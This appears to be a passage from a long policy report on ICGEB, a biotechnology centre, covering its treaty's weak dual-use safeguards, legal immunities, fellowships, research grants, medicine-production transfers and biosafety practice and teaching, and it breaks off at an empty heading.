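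The Centre has less money because most rich countries are not members. The United States and Japan would have paid large shares under any scale based on UN contributions. The scientific loss is smaller, because the Centre still collaborates with laboratories in Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, although its fellowships and grants are for nationals of member states. The effect on security is mixed. Governments with long experience of controlling exports of dual-use equipment have no vote on the Board and cannot propose safeguards there, but they also have no treaty duties towards the Centre, so they remain free to refuse it a sale.

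### What "peaceful uses" commits anyone to

The Statutes use the word "peaceful" in three passages about the Centre's purpose. The preamble recognises a need for "peaceful uses" of genetic engineering, Article 2 makes cooperation in such uses the Centre's first objective, and Article 14 requires the Centre to use its patents "for peaceful purposes". None of these phrases was in UNIDO's August draft, which referred only to the benefit of mankind. Delegates must have added them in the five weeks before the signing. UNIDO's report on the Madrid meeting records no debate about weapons, but somebody there had considered military uses enough to change the text.

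The change did little, because a preamble creates no duties of its own and the two articles bind the Centre rather than its member governments. Members have to pay, respect the independence of the staff, honour the Centre's immunities and let trainees in. No member promises to use what its scientists learn in Trieste or New Delhi only for peaceful ends.

A country does not have to join the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) before it joins the Centre. Iraq was the first state to ratify the Centre's Statutes, in February 1985, six years before it ratified the BWC. Egypt has been a member since the Statutes took effect, and has signed the BWC but not ratified it. Syria had also signed but not ratified the BWC when it joined the Centre in 2001. The Statutes did not require anyone to check whether members like these misused the Centre.

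The Statutes also lack the other usual safeguards. They do not make training, advice, grants or materials conditional on a promise about their use, and they do not provide for inspections of the places where former trainees work. They contain no power to suspend or expel a member, even one with a weapons programme, and the only penalty the Board has ever tried to add is the loss of a member's vote for unpaid contributions. Article 14 also limits what the Board could do about a suspect member, because it forbids rules on access to the Centre's intellectual property that are "prejudicial to any Member or group of Members".

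The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also spreads a dual-use technology, but it works very differently. A state that receives a nuclear project through the IAEA must promise not to use the help for any military purpose and accept inspectors. The agency can cut off a violator and report it to the Security Council. A biological version of these safeguards would have been much weaker, because inspectors can weigh and count uranium, but a microbe multiplies from a single cell.

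The founders knew the IAEA well. The Statutes name it as a possible observer, donor and partner, and Salam's physics centre in Trieste was part of the agency. But when UNIDO's secretariat explained its draft, it instead cited CERN, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and an institute for systems analysis near Vienna as models. These were research institutes, whose members did not expect one another to turn the results into weapons. Even so, CERN's 1953 convention rules out any concern with work for military requirements. The Statutes do not include even that restriction.

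The Statutes have a reasonable defence. Nearly all the Centre's members also belong to the BWC, so the Statutes were never the only law that applied. A promise of peaceful use would not have stopped a government that was already willing to break the ban on weapons. The Statutes also allow safeguards, though they require none. The Board must approve every state that wants to accede. It also sets the Centre's general policies, so it could demand undertakings from trainees or grant-holders without amending the Statutes. The director and the Council can decline a project that worries them.

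I would put more weight on the promise than this defence does.

If a government had made such a promise and then broken it, the Centre would have had clear grounds to cut off that government's fellowships. Under the existing treaty, the Board would have to argue about general objectives. Adding a promise now would be difficult because an amendment binds only the members that ratify it, and a government with something to hide could decline to do so.

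### Openness and immunity

Governments changed several other parts of UNIDO's draft before they signed.

| Subject | UNIDO's draft, August 1983 | Statutes, September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Research results | The Centre "may publish" them | The Centre "shall publish" them |
| Access to intellectual property | Members only | Members and other developing countries |
| Inviolable premises | The headquarters | All premises |
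| Disputes between members | International Court of Justice, if one party asks | Any peaceful means in the UN Charter, if the disputing parties ask |
| Amendments | In force when two thirds of all members approve | In force only for members that ratify |

Each of these changes either widened access or made the treaty harder to enforce or tighten. There is no sign that anyone intended to weaken security. Developing countries wanted results that rich countries could not restrict, and governments generally dislike compulsory courts.

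The only exception to the duty to publish is for the Centre's policy on intellectual property, which lets it hold back a result to protect a patent. The treaty has no exception for a result that would help someone make a virus more dangerous. The practical safeguard is not to start such work, and the Council can recommend this when it reviews the programme. Dozens of governments that distrust one another own these laboratories, and the duty to publish also improves security by making it harder for any of them to use a Component for secret research. It does not protect against readers who misuse the published results.

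Article 13 makes the Centre's premises inviolable and its property immune from search, confiscation and any other interference by a government or court. It also protects the Centre from lawsuits unless the Centre waives its immunity, so a neighbour who fell ill after a laboratory accident could not count on a court hearing. The Financial Regulations partly offset this by requiring the director-general to insure against claims for injury or death caused by gross negligence or reckless acts. They do not mention ordinary carelessness, which is a more likely cause of accidents.

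The same article exempts the Centre from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" of articles for its official use. The wording closely follows the UN's 1946 convention on immunities, and the drafters probably copied it without thinking of fermenters or cultures. Read literally, it would let the Centre send a controlled item out of Italy for official use without regard to Italian export rules. The scope of "official use" is debatable, since exchanging materials is one of the activities the Centre exists to promote. The exemption does not bind suppliers in the United States, Germany or Japan. Spain entered a reservation to this paragraph but never ratified the treaty.

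Trainees have a right to enter, stay in and leave the member states where they train, and governments must issue any visas promptly and free of charge. The treaty contains no exception for security. This is a significant concession, because governments use visa checks, among other methods, to screen foreign students of sensitive subjects. It is limited by the Centre's power to choose its trainees, which lets it turn down an applicant before any right of entry arises.

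The last paragraph of Article 13 balances these immunities with a duty to cooperate. The Centre must work "at all times" with the authorities of the host state and other members to help the administration of justice, secure respect for national laws and prevent abuse of its immunities. A host that suspected a theft from a freezer could invoke this duty, and a director who refused to help would be in breach of the treaty. But the paragraph sets no procedure or deadline and does not say who decides what counts as abuse. In practice it relies on the Centre's goodwill, though the Centre has a strong reason to cooperate with the governments that provide most of its funding.

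Some governments attached reservations or declarations to the treaty. When Italy ratified, it declared that it would apply the immunities only within the limits of Italian law until it had a headquarters agreement with the Centre. Chile reserved the right to expropriate the Centre's property by law in the public interest, and the Board accepted this in April 1994. Of the eight states with reservations or declarations in the register's main list, only Colombia raised safety. When it ratified in 1997, it declared that the inviolability of the Centre's premises would not prevent its authorities from inspecting them for compliance with laws on biosecurity, health and natural resources. It added that any safety regulations the Council approved must not conflict with Colombia's own.

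Colombia has never housed a Component, so its declaration is untested. The competition to host the Latin American site gives other governments a chance to ask for something similar. The Centre must sign a headquarters agreement with its host, on terms the Board approves, so a bidder could include a right of inspection in that agreement without waiting for 69 governments to amend the Statutes.

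## What does the Centre transfer, and what has it built?

Sixty-six of the Centre's 69 members host none of its three laboratories. In return for their contributions, these members get courses, training places in the laboratories, small research grants, a formal link between a national institute and the Centre, and production methods for their companies. They receive some equipment, but mostly skills.

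### Fellowships

ICGEB's long fellowships are open only to nationals of member states. Under the rules in *Arturo Falaschi PhD Fellowships*, applicants write to the leader of a research group that could host them, agree on a project and obtain a written statement of support. The application then goes to the Liaison Officer, who represents the applicant's home country in dealings with the Centre. If the Liaison Officer endorses it, a committee at the Centre judges the project, the candidate's record and the likely benefit to the home country. *Arturo Falaschi Postdoctoral Fellowships* describes the same procedure for scientists who already have a doctorate.

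| Fellowship (2026) | Length | Requirements | Monthly stipend: Trieste / New Delhi / Cape Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | 3 years, plus 1 possible | Honours degree for Trieste, master's for the other two | €1,500 / $1,122 / 16,500 rand |
| Postdoctoral | 2 years, plus 1 possible | Recent PhD or 3 years of research; preference for under-35s | €2,300 / $1,749 / 27,500 rand |
| Short-term postdoctoral | 1 to 6 months | Same as for postdoctoral | Same as for postdoctoral |

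The Centre also covers travel in both directions, health insurance, visa costs and a doctoral student's tuition fees, but nothing for families. Doctoral students receive their degrees from a partner university, such as the Open University in Britain or Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. The most successful postdoctoral fellows can apply for a grant to start their own laboratory in a member state. The 2026 calls do not require anyone to stay in their home country after returning.

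Short fellowships are for learning a technique or finishing a joint project. Those for doctoral students last one to twelve months, according to fundsforNGOs' *Arturo Falaschi Short-term PhD Fellowships 2026* (2026). In its September 2026 round for postdoctoral scientists, ICGEB introduced a preliminary stage in which prospective supervisors choose who can submit a full application. The published steps for that round do not include endorsement by the home country, so governments may have less say over a six-month visit than over a PhD. Smaller schemes send scientists from one member state to another, to China, or to the Elettra synchrotron in Trieste, a machine whose X-rays reveal the structure of proteins. Norway helps pay for separate biosecurity fellowships, according to ICGEB.

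The endorsement rule gives each government a veto over which of its own scientists learn these techniques at length. That makes sense if the purpose is to serve the home country, whose officials should know what it needs. But a government with bad intentions would have the same veto, and the three selection criteria do not mention the risk of misuse.

An undated ICGEB flyer gives a total of more than 800 fellowships of three or four years. Including shorter stays, the Centre trained over 330 fellows in 2019, according to slides from ICGEB (2022). Figures for recent years are less complete. ICGEB reported that applications "increased dramatically" in 2025 but gave no number. In New Delhi, 67 researchers from 22 countries completed or began training between 2023 and 2026, according to IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh visits ICGEB Trieste in Italy* (2026), which relied on an Indian government statement.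 The 350 fellowships for African scientists mentioned earlier amount to about 17 a year since the Cape Town Component opened, on a continent where the Centre has 24 member states.

### Courses

Courses reach many more people for much less time. Universities and institutes in member states apply to the Centre for money to hold them, usually with a local co-sponsor, and the Centre also runs meetings in its own laboratories. In 2019 it held 31 meetings and courses in 20 countries, with more than 1,200 participants, an average of about 40 at each. This total includes both practical courses and ordinary scientific conferences, so it is a poor measure of how many people learned to do something new. Participants make contacts and perhaps learn a technique, but they don't receive a degree or any money for their laboratory.

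### A grant of €75,000

CRP grants, which the Centre has awarded since 1988, pay for research in the scientist's own laboratory. Under the 2026 call, applicants must hold a post at a university or research institute in a member state. Laboratories in Italy may not apply, though those in India and South Africa may. Every project needs a foreign partner with a real share of the work, who can be in a non-member country. One category, the Early Career Return Grant, is for scientists aged 40 or under who have spent at least two years abroad and returned home within the past two years.

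Suppose that a virologist in Senegal applies for the maximum grant of €25,000 a year for 36 months, or €75,000 in total. The virologist must submit the full proposal online by 30 April. Senegal's Liaison Officer may endorse only three standard applications and two return grant applications. Countries with more candidates have to choose among them. Türkiye's research council, TÜBİTAK, runs its own preliminary evaluation, according to its *ICGEB Collaborative Research Programme (CRP) Open for Applications*. A committee of experts then rejects the weaker endorsed proposals and sends the others to independent reviewers, and a committee at the Centre makes the final choice. If the application succeeds, the virologist's institute signs an agreement with the Centre and receives the first instalment, usually early the next year.

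ICGEB's *General Information & Conditions for Application* (2025) limits how the institute can spend the money.

| Item | Limit | Maximum from a €75,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 30% | €22,500 |
| Sequencing and similar services by outside laboratories | 20% | €15,000 |
| Conferences and field trips | 10% | €7,500 |
| Journals, books and publication fees | 5% | €3,750 |

The rest goes on chemicals and other supplies, and on training, including up to three months of visits to learn a technique elsewhere or bring in someone to teach it. No single piece of equipment may cost more than €10,000, so the institute can use the grant to buy an incubator but not a large sequencing machine. The grant does not cover the virologist's salary, rent, repairs or administration. The Centre pays the second instalment only after it has approved an annual report and the institute has spent and accounted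 for at least 80 per cent of the first, which is €20,000. The institute keeps the equipment when the project ends.

The 2025 rules allowed stipends only for long-term trainees from other member countries. The Senegalese laboratory could therefore have paid a Kenyan student but not a local one, even though the programme was meant to build local capacity. In May 2026 the Board changed the rules to allow up to 30 per cent of CRP funding to support local students and postdoctoral researchers. If the limit applies to each grant, the virologist could spend up to €22,500 on them.

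In a rich country, €75,000 would pay for roughly one postdoctoral researcher for a year. It buys more in Dakar, but only if the laboratory already has a building, reliable electricity and a paid scientist. The grants therefore suit countries with institutes that already work reasonably well, and do much less for countries without them.

Few applicants succeed. ICGEB announced that it had received 847 applications for 2026, but did not say how many awards it would make. Winners from that round would normally start in early 2027. In 2019 the Centre awarded 19 grants, worth €914,000 in total, or about €48,000 each. Its slides also mention 73 projects under way, which suggests about 24 new ones a year, since a project can last three years at most. If the Centre makes between 19 and 24 awards from the 2026 round, the success rate will be between 2 and 3 per cent.

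National quotas account for most of the rejections. The 68 eligible countries could endorse at most 340 applications, so at least 507 of the 847, or 60 per cent, had to fail before any outside scientist judged them. On the same assumptions, endorsed applications would have at least a 6 or 7 per cent chance of funding, and a better one if some countries did not fill their quotas. The quotas stop large countries from taking most of the money, but the fourth-best standard proposal from Brazil or India cannot win even if it is better than anything from a smaller country.

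The flyer lists a total of more than 420 projects and €17 million, or about €40,000 each. African scientists have won 110 grants since the Cape Town Component opened, or five or six a year. The Italian development agency now funds additional grants for researchers in Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda, according to ICGEB, although Uganda has not yet finished joining the Centre.

### Affiliated Centres

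The Board can give affiliated status to national institutes that meet its scientific standards. ICGEB also has a growing group of Regional Research Centres, according to its *Work with us*. One, in Taizhou, China, has 3,000 square metres for research on vaccines, biological drugs and diagnostic tests.

The founders offered affiliation as a consolation to the losing bidders, and its effect is the hardest of all to judge. Affiliates get prestige and contacts, but there seems to be no public account of how much money or training each has received because of its status. Many would probably exist anyway. Pakistan's affiliate in Faisalabad, for example, belongs to the country's atomic energy commission and has about 400 staff, more than half as many as the Centre itself. The Centre may well have helped to train some of them, but it would be wrong to credit it with building the whole institute.

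### Recipes for medicines

The most complete help the Centre offers is to transfer production methods to companies. Most of these methods are for making biosimilars, close copies of biological medicines whose patents have expired. They include insulin, interferons for viral hepatitis and multiple sclerosis, and erythropoietin, which treats anaemia in kidney patients. The Centre can also supply the method for making the protein used in hepatitis B vaccines.

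According to ICGEB's slides, a company that signs an agreement usually sends several employees to train in the Centre's laboratories. It also receives genetically modified strains that make the protein, and written protocols for producing it, purifying it and checking its quality. The strains save the company from having to engineer its own cells. The training supplies tacit knowledge, such as how a healthy culture looks and what to do when a purification goes wrong. A company with only the protocols would probably spend months on trial and error.

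*ICGEB* (Craig, 2021), a set of slides by the head of the Centre's biosafety group, reports 70 agreements in 20 countries since 2005 and more than 100 company scientists trained. It also claims that most of the companies now make biosimilars with the Centre's methods, and that local production makes the medicines cheaper and easier to get. The slides do not name the companies that make the medicines, or give sales, prices or numbers of patients, so readers cannot check what would otherwise be the best evidence in the Centre's favour. The pace is also modest, as the Centre signed four agreements with industry in 2019.

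Some of the agreements are with companies in Cuba, Iran, Russia and Syria. Patients there may struggle to get imported drugs, so they have good reason to want a neutral international supplier. Officials who control exports of dual-use equipment might be concerned, because the companies learned industrial fermentation as well as how to make interferon. However, the production strains are not dangerous, and a company that already makes medicines would have had much of the skill before it signed.

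The Centre now puts part of this teaching online. ICGEB's *Video based training* offers modules on insulin, growth hormone and several other proteins as an alternative to training on site, covering the whole process from the cell to the purified product. If companies can learn the process from videos, tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people often assume. But the Centre has continued to invest in teaching at the bench, which suggests it does not think videos are enough for everyone. Its courses for company staff take place in new production laboratories in Trieste. Area Science Park, which runs a science park there, describes the laboratories as resembling a modern pharmaceutical company.

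### From a grant to 44 processing centres

The Centre's favourite success story began with a CRP grant to Addisu Fekadu Andeta, a researcher at Arba Minch University in southern Ethiopia. Andeta works on enset, a relative of the banana that is a staple food for more than 20 million Ethiopians. People traditionally ferment its starchy pulp for two to four months before eating it, and much of it spoils. Andeta's group developed starter cultures, selected microbes that make the fermentation faster and more predictable. It also improved the fermentation vessels and mechanised some of the hard manual work, most of which women do.

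ICGEB (2026) reports that between 2022 and early 2026, fermentation time fell to seven days, losses after harvest fell from as much as 45 per cent to below 2 per cent, and the number of community processing centres rose from 3 to 44. It also reports that the wider initiative created more than 4,000 direct jobs. Lucy Enset, a company run by women, employs 100 people and can process three tonnes a day. The Centre helped to launch the company's starter cultures in April 2025, with money from Italy's foreign ministry.

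The basic story is credible, and the work has impressed people outside the Centre. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gave Andeta a share of an achievement award in October 2026. The numbers deserve more caution because they come from an announcement that also calls for support for a three-year expansion, with a target of 18 million disease-free seedlings by 2029. Four thousand jobs would be about 90 for each processing centre, which seems high unless the count includes growers and traders. ICGEB's *Science Reaching People* goes further, calling the project the foundation of "an entirely new industry", although Ethiopians have been growing and fermenting enset for a very long time.

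The CRP grant was probably important, but it is hard to say how important. Andeta was already publishing on enset fermentation with Belgian scientists in 2018, so the idea did not depend on the Centre. Growing to 44 centres also took far more than €75,000, and Italian aid supplied some of the money. The Centre seems to have backed a good scientist early, at low cost, and then used its connections in Rome to find larger sums. The project is also nearly ideal for a dual-use institution, because a faster way to ferment enset is almost useless for causing harm.

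### A virus laboratory in Maiduguri

A project in north-eastern Nigeria bore more directly on the dual-use problem. Marycelin Baba runs a polio laboratory at the University of Maiduguri Teaching Hospital, in the state where the Boko Haram insurgency began. With a CRP grant and short fellowships, her laboratory and the Centre set out to create a reference laboratory for arboviruses, the viruses that mosquitoes and ticks carry, such as dengue. The Centre transferred three kinds of test. One detects antibodies in blood, another detects the virus's genetic material, and the third requires technicians to grow live virus in cells and measure how well a patient's antibodies stop it.

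The work led to a survey, published in 2013, that found signs of arbovirus infection in patients whose doctors suspected malaria or typhoid. This matters for treatment because malaria drugs do not work against dengue. In its slides, ICGEB lists the survey and the transfer of the tests as achievements, and the reference laboratory as the aim. It does not say there whether the laboratory still does this work, which would be the best measure of capacity.

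### Training vaccine makers

The course for African vaccine makers ended on 20 November 2026, so it is too early to judge it. The ten trainees also included people from Ghana, Morocco and South Africa. At least one, Randa Hamed Ali, works for Egypt's drug regulator rather than a manufacturer, which is probably a strength, since a new vaccine plant needs inspectors who understand it. ICGEB's *Technology Transfer Training Strengthens Global Biomanufacturing Capacity* (2026) describes an earlier edition in April, with ten other participants from countries including Bangladesh, China, India and Senegal.

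Twenty people a year is not many, but unlike some new PhDs, they already have jobs where they can use what they learn. The only evidence of success in ICGEB's account of the November course is a participant's praise. A better test would be whether the participants' employers make and license a vaccine in the next few years, though that would depend mostly on things the course cannot provide, such as capital and governments willing to pay more for African vaccines.

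### What outsiders have found

Almost all the evidence so far comes from the Centre itself. Its journal output is easier to check. The flyer reports more than 200 papers in 2019, over 2,700 in total by the date it was issued, and more than 70 active patents. Independent referees reviewed the papers, which show that the Components do serious research. But the papers are little evidence of capacity in Burundi or Peru, because most of their authors presumably worked in Trieste, New Delhi or Cape Town. The Council of Scientific Advisers, whose annual reviews ICGEB describes, also judges the Components' science and not what happened to the people who left.

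UNIDO reviewed projects that donors had financed through its trust funds, and 38 per cent of these related to the Centre. The Centre was the largest recipient in the review, but UNIDO seems not to have examined its projects closely. The in-depth evaluations that UNIDO lists were of projects financed by Denmark, Japan, Britain and Nigeria, while other projects got desk reviews or file searches.

The physics centre that Abdus Salam founded in Trieste, ICTP, has done better at following up its alumni. Its published evaluation for 2012 to 2023 combined interviews and publication data with a tracer study, which asked former participants what they had done next. The evaluators concluded that ICTP was helping to narrow the scientific gap between rich and poor countries. They particularly credited a programme that keeps scientists in contact with Trieste for years after they go home, which they said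 had helped research hubs to form in their countries. One stated aim of the evaluation was to showcase ICTP's successes, so it was not a neutral audit.

There seems to be no comparable public study of ICGEB's alumni, and so no reliable figure for how many went home, stayed in science or trained others. This is a serious gap after almost forty years of fellowships. Return grants and success stories show that some people go back, but not whether this is typical, and the Centre has good reasons to publicise the best cases. It even awards two prizes a year for the grants that best combine research, training and work with other countries, according to ICGEB (2024).

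Nobody appears to have estimated what would have happened without the Centre. Cuba's success suggests that a determined government could develop biotechnology on its own, and scientists good enough to win a fellowship in Trieste might have found one in Boston or Paris. But a scientist who trains in Boston may be less likely to return home, and few funders in rich countries would pay for supplies in a Maiduguri laboratory.

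The Centre could answer part of this question cheaply. Its reviewers already rank far more CRP proposals than it can fund. Applicants just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it, so comparing their publications, students and jobs five years later would give a fair estimate of what a grant achieves. The Centre makes about 20 awards a year, so it would have to combine many rounds, but it has held them since 1988.

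### Do the hosts get too much?

A common worry about organisations like this is that the countries with the laboratories get most of the benefit, and the Centre's own figures give some support to it. The Components' jobs, equipment, visiting speakers and spending are all in three countries. Craig's slides list eleven recipients of diagnostic and agricultural technology, most of them Indian, including makers of hepatitis C tests and insect-resistant seeds. The New Delhi Component also has a new biofoundry, an automated laboratory for engineering microbes, and its improved crops have entered national field trials in India. In South Africa, nine short fellowships in 2024 went to scientists from universities that apartheid had disadvantaged, under a worthwhile but domestic programme that the Centre runs with the South African government (ICGEB, 2024).

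The Centre has a fairly good reply. The hosts pay most of the bills, and other members would have to pay much more for laboratories of the same quality. Some of the rules also work against the hosts. Italian laboratories cannot win CRP grants, and India, with 1.4 billion people, can endorse no more applications than Eritrea. Postdoctoral fellows may not train in their own country unless they have worked abroad for at least the past three years, so an Indian scientist living in India has to go to Trieste or Cape Town. The call for PhD students has no such rule.

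Concentration therefore seems to be a problem for research and for technology from New Delhi, but much less so for grants. For fellowships it is hard to tell, because the Centre's headline figures do not separate host countries from the rest. The African totals, for instance, do not show how many fellowships and grants went to South Africans. The Centre must have these numbers, since every applicant has to state a nationality or institution, and publishing them would settle much of the argument.

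## How did the Centre practise and teach biosafety?

The three host countries get the laboratories and most of the jobs, and they also bear the risk of an accident. In Trieste, the Centre studies live viruses for outside researchers. *Pathogen Research*, a web page about the service, lists viruses including HIV, dengue, yellow fever, West Nile, H1N1 influenza and the virus that causes Covid-19. In New Delhi, the Centre has a facility for exposing animals to airborne tuberculosis, which is a standard way to test a vaccine.

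### Four levels of containment

Biologists grade laboratories from 1 to 4 by how dangerous the work is. Level 1 is an ordinary bench for harmless microbes such as baker's yeast, and the main precaution is washing hands. Level 2 is for microbes that can make people ill but rarely do so through the air. Staff restrict entry and use ventilated cabinets for any step that might release droplets. Level 3 is for dangerous microbes that people can catch by breathing them in. INFRAFRONTIER's *New BSL-3 Laboratory for Work with Small Laboratory Rodents* gives the viruses behind Covid-19 and MERS as examples. Level 4 is for viruses like Ebola, and staff there often wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

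The biosafety level required depends on the task as well as the microbe. A hospital can test a swab for the Covid-19 virus at Level 2, but growing the virus normally requires Level 3.

Trieste already had a Level 3 laboratory when the pandemic began. South-South Galaxy's *ICGEB launches COVID-19/SARS-CoV-2 Resource Platform* (2020) describes it as suitable for work on the coronavirus, and that spring the Centre's scientists helped to isolate the virus from patients in northern Italy. It is unclear whether the new laboratory that ICGEB showed the Indian minister replaces the old one or adds to it.

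Only researchers authorised for such work may enter the Level 2 and Level 3 rooms in Trieste, but the Centre's staff can do the experiments for outsiders without authorisation. The Level 3 rooms can hold mice, rats, guinea pigs and hamsters, and in special cases a few ferrets for studying how a virus spreads. Experiments on ferrets are the most sensitive because ferrets catch and pass on influenza much as people do. In 2011, virologists elsewhere set off an international dispute by adapting bird flu to spread between ferrets. There is no sign that the Centre has done anything similar.

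ICGEB's *New Delhi, India* lists a Level 3 facility on the campus as well as the tuberculosis one. BioSpectrum India's *New facility at ICGEB* (2005) reported that the tuberculosis facility, then still planned, would have "P4" biosafety, which normally means Level 4. Tuberculosis rarely requires Level 4, so the report was probably mistaken, or the Centre scaled the plan down. No Component is publicly known to have a Level 4 laboratory.

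The Cape Town Component is different because it opened in a building belonging to another institution, the University of Cape Town's Institute of Infectious Disease and Molecular Medicine (South African Government, *Science and Technology on opening of International Centre for Genetic Engineering*, 2007). The institute lists a Level 3 laboratory among its shared facilities. The Component has a research group on emerging viruses (ICGEB slides, 2022), and it presumably uses the institute's facilities when it needs them.

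### Whose rules apply on inviolable premises?

The Centre's premises are inviolable under the Statutes, so a government cannot simply send inspectors to enforce laboratory safety, as it normally would. Italy's host agreement, signed in June 2021 and published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2022) after parliament approved it, gives the clearest account of what happens instead.

None of the agreement's 21 articles deals with biosafety. Article 18 obliges everyone who enjoys immunity under the agreement to obey Italian law, and the Centre to help the authorities apply it, so Italian safety law applies inside the Trieste premises. Under Article 7, however, Italian officials, including safety inspectors, may enter on duty only with the director's consent and on conditions the director approves. In a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action, officials may presume consent if they cannot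 reach the director in time.

L'Indipendente's *Il governo concede l'immunità e l'inviolabilità al bio-laboratorio di Trieste* (2022) overstated the Centre's independence when it called it a sort of state within a state and said the agreement ruled out any Italian supervision of its work. The article quoted the rule on consent but left out the emergency exception and the duty to obey Italian law. It also quoted Italy's contribution of €10 million a year, which gives Italy most of its leverage. Italy also provides the buildings free of charge and can end the agreement on six months' notice, so a director who refused entry to a safety inspector would be taking a large financial risk.

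That leverage works best in a serious dispute. It is of little use for the routine problems that ordinary inspections catch, such as a filter six months overdue for testing, because these are too minor to justify threatening to close an institute. The agreement provides only for direct negotiation if the two sides disagree about what it requires.

The agreement improves the position of a neighbour who falls ill after an accident. The Centre must insure itself against third-party claims connected with its premises. It must also repay the Italian government for any compensation the government has to pay because of negligence by the Centre's staff. This duty to repay covers ordinary negligence, so it goes further than the insurance rule in the Centre's Financial Regulations.

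Guidelines from ICMR, India's medical research council, set out how to test a Level 3 laboratory before use and how to apply for certification. An expert committee appointed by the responsible ministry reports on the application, and the institute's own biosafety committee signs an undertaking. There seems to be no public record of whether the Centre's New Delhi facility has this certificate.

In South Africa, the University of Cape Town has a biosafety committee and a published policy that directs its scientists to follow the national regulations on hazardous biological agents and the law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Groenewald's guideline, *Biosafety and biosecurity compliance in research, teaching, or testing activities* (2026), explains which organisms and activities require permits or a registered facility. The Component works in the university's buildings but is legally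 separate, and no public document seems to state whether the university's committee oversees it. The Government Gazette's *Notice 864 of 2008* (2008) gave the Component immunity from legal process until South Africa and the Centre could conclude a full agreement. The notice requires cooperation with the authorities but does not mention biosafety.

### Who approves the experiments?

The Statutes require the Council of Scientific Advisers to approve the Centre's safety regulations. The Centre's own scientists are responsible for safety day to day. In Trieste, the virologist Alessandro Marcello coordinates the containment facilities and the Centre's work on biosafety and biosecurity, according to ICGEB's *Alessandro Marcello*. He also leads a group that works on dengue, West Nile and Covid-19 viruses, so he coordinates facilities that his own group needs. New Delhi's biosafety officer, Neeti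 Sanan-Mishra, runs a plant biology research group.

This is common in research institutes, and it has advantages. A virologist knows which steps are dangerous and would be among the first exposed if the airflow failed. But somebody else should approve the virologist's experiments, and a plant biologist who oversees tuberculosis work needs expert advice. The Centre may well have committees that approve experiments and give this advice. It does not appear to have published their membership or minutes, its safety regulations, any inspection reports or a record of accidents.

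Few laboratories publish their accidents, so the Centre's silence is not suspicious in itself. But unlike an ordinary institute, the Centre does not face inspectors who can arrive uninvited, so it has more reason than most to show outsiders its safety records. For example, it could invite the Italian, Indian and South African authorities to inspect it every year, and publish their findings, without giving up any immunity.

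### From a voluntary code to a treaty

The Centre's teaching on biosafety is much better documented than its practice. The teaching has dealt mostly with GMOs in fields and food, and much less with viruses in laboratories.

In 1991 UNIDO, which was still running the Centre as a project, produced a voluntary code of conduct for releasing organisms into the environment. Many developing countries had no law on such releases, and companies were beginning to look for places to test modified crops. Under the code, governments would set up national authorities to review releases, and researchers would assess the risks first. The Centre began its biosafety courses the same year. The timing suggests a connection, but there seems to be no public account of what the Centre's scientists contributed to the code.

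*Activities of the ICGEB in the Area of GMO Biosafety Capacity Building* (Tepfer and Ripandelli, 2005), written by two of the Centre's staff, gives the fullest history of the courses. The Centre held one or two workshops a year, and by 2005 some 900 scientists from more than 80 countries had attended, about 60 a year. They included officials who had to rule on GMOs and researchers who wanted to make them. In 1997 the Centre set up a Biosafety Unit to run this work.

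Demand grew because of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000 and in force since 2003. It gives a country the right to decide, after a risk assessment, whether to let in a living GMO intended for release there. To use that right well, a country needs people who can read a risk assessment. In the preamble, which appears in Italian in Law Insider's *Protocollo di Cartagena sulla biosicurezza*, the governments acknowledged that many developing countries have limited capacity to deal with the risks.

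The Centre responded partly with databases. One held more than 5,000 scientific articles on possible harm from GMOs, which officials could search through the treaty's information service. Italy's environment ministry paid for another, which indexed 475 risk assessments by 18 authorities, covering 122 genetic modifications in 14 plant species. An official in a country with no experience of modified maize could look up how other authorities had judged the same plant. The databases were probably some of the most useful help the Centre gave, because they cost little and officials could use them without winning a place on a course.

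The courses also changed in 2005. Before then, they taught general principles. The 2004 course, which the Centre ran with Italy's institute for overseas agronomy, had 44 participants from 22 countries. In 2005, 36 people from 17 countries practised using the scientific data behind real decisions.

At the end of 2004 the Centre also opened a small outpost at Ca' Tron, near Treviso, with money from an Italian foundation, the Fondazione Cassamarca. Two research groups there studied plant viruses and bacteria, and planned to design disease-resistant GM crops with fewer environmental risks. The site also hosted the biosafety workshops. In May 2008 it held an eleven-day course on evaluating applications to release GM crops, according to ISAAA's *ICGEB GMO Biosafety Workshops* (2007).

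### Courses for African regulators

By the 2010s the unit, now called the Biosafety Group, was working more in the countries themselves. *An Introduction to ICGEB* (Craig, 2021) lists 31 countries where it was active between 2012 and 2018. Twelve were in Africa and 17 were in the Americas, the latter mostly small Caribbean states. Several of the 31 were not members of the Centre. None was in Asia, although the Centre has a laboratory in New Delhi. The group helped to draft laws and set up administrative systems, placed officials alongside experienced regulators and paid for master's degrees.

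*A Curriculum-Based Approach to Teaching Biosafety Through eLearning* (Ndolo, Wach, Rüdelsheim and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed account of this period and describes three of the Centre's problems. Workshops reach only the people who attend, are expensive to repeat elsewhere, and lose their effect when the money runs out. African regulators also told Ndolo and colleagues that earlier attempts to build a training programme had failed because nobody had designed them around the regulators' needs.

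The group's answer was a set of online modules, funded by the Gates Foundation as part of a project for sub-Saharan Africa. The core subjects were:

- biosafety and biosecurity
- regulatory frameworks
- risk analysis
- containment
- environmental safety
- food safety
- social and economic effects

At least two experts wrote each module, and outside specialists reviewed it. Students take an exam with questions drawn at random from a larger bank, so neighbours in a classroom don't get the same paper. Each university or agency that offers the course sets its own pass mark and number of resits. That makes the course easy to adopt, but the standard needed to pass may vary between countries.

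Ndolo and colleagues describe the design thoroughly but do not report how many people enrolled, passed or used the training at work. This is understandable, because the programme was fairly new when their article came out.

The group's successor is the Regulatory Science Group, whose name appears in a Global Solutions Initiative profile. Regulatory science means the methods and evidence that officials use to judge whether a product is safe. The Centre now also advises on policy for newer techniques. ICGEB's *The Future of Biotech Governance* describes its part in a 2025 meeting at Asilomar, fifty years after the original one. It also took part in talks at Stanford University on synthetic biology guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to the same source.

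A newer series of courses on pathogens includes laboratory biosafety and risk assessment. It has trained over 150 people of more than 30 nationalities, according to ICGEB's *Advances in Global Pandemic Preparedness*.

### A risk assessment, step by step

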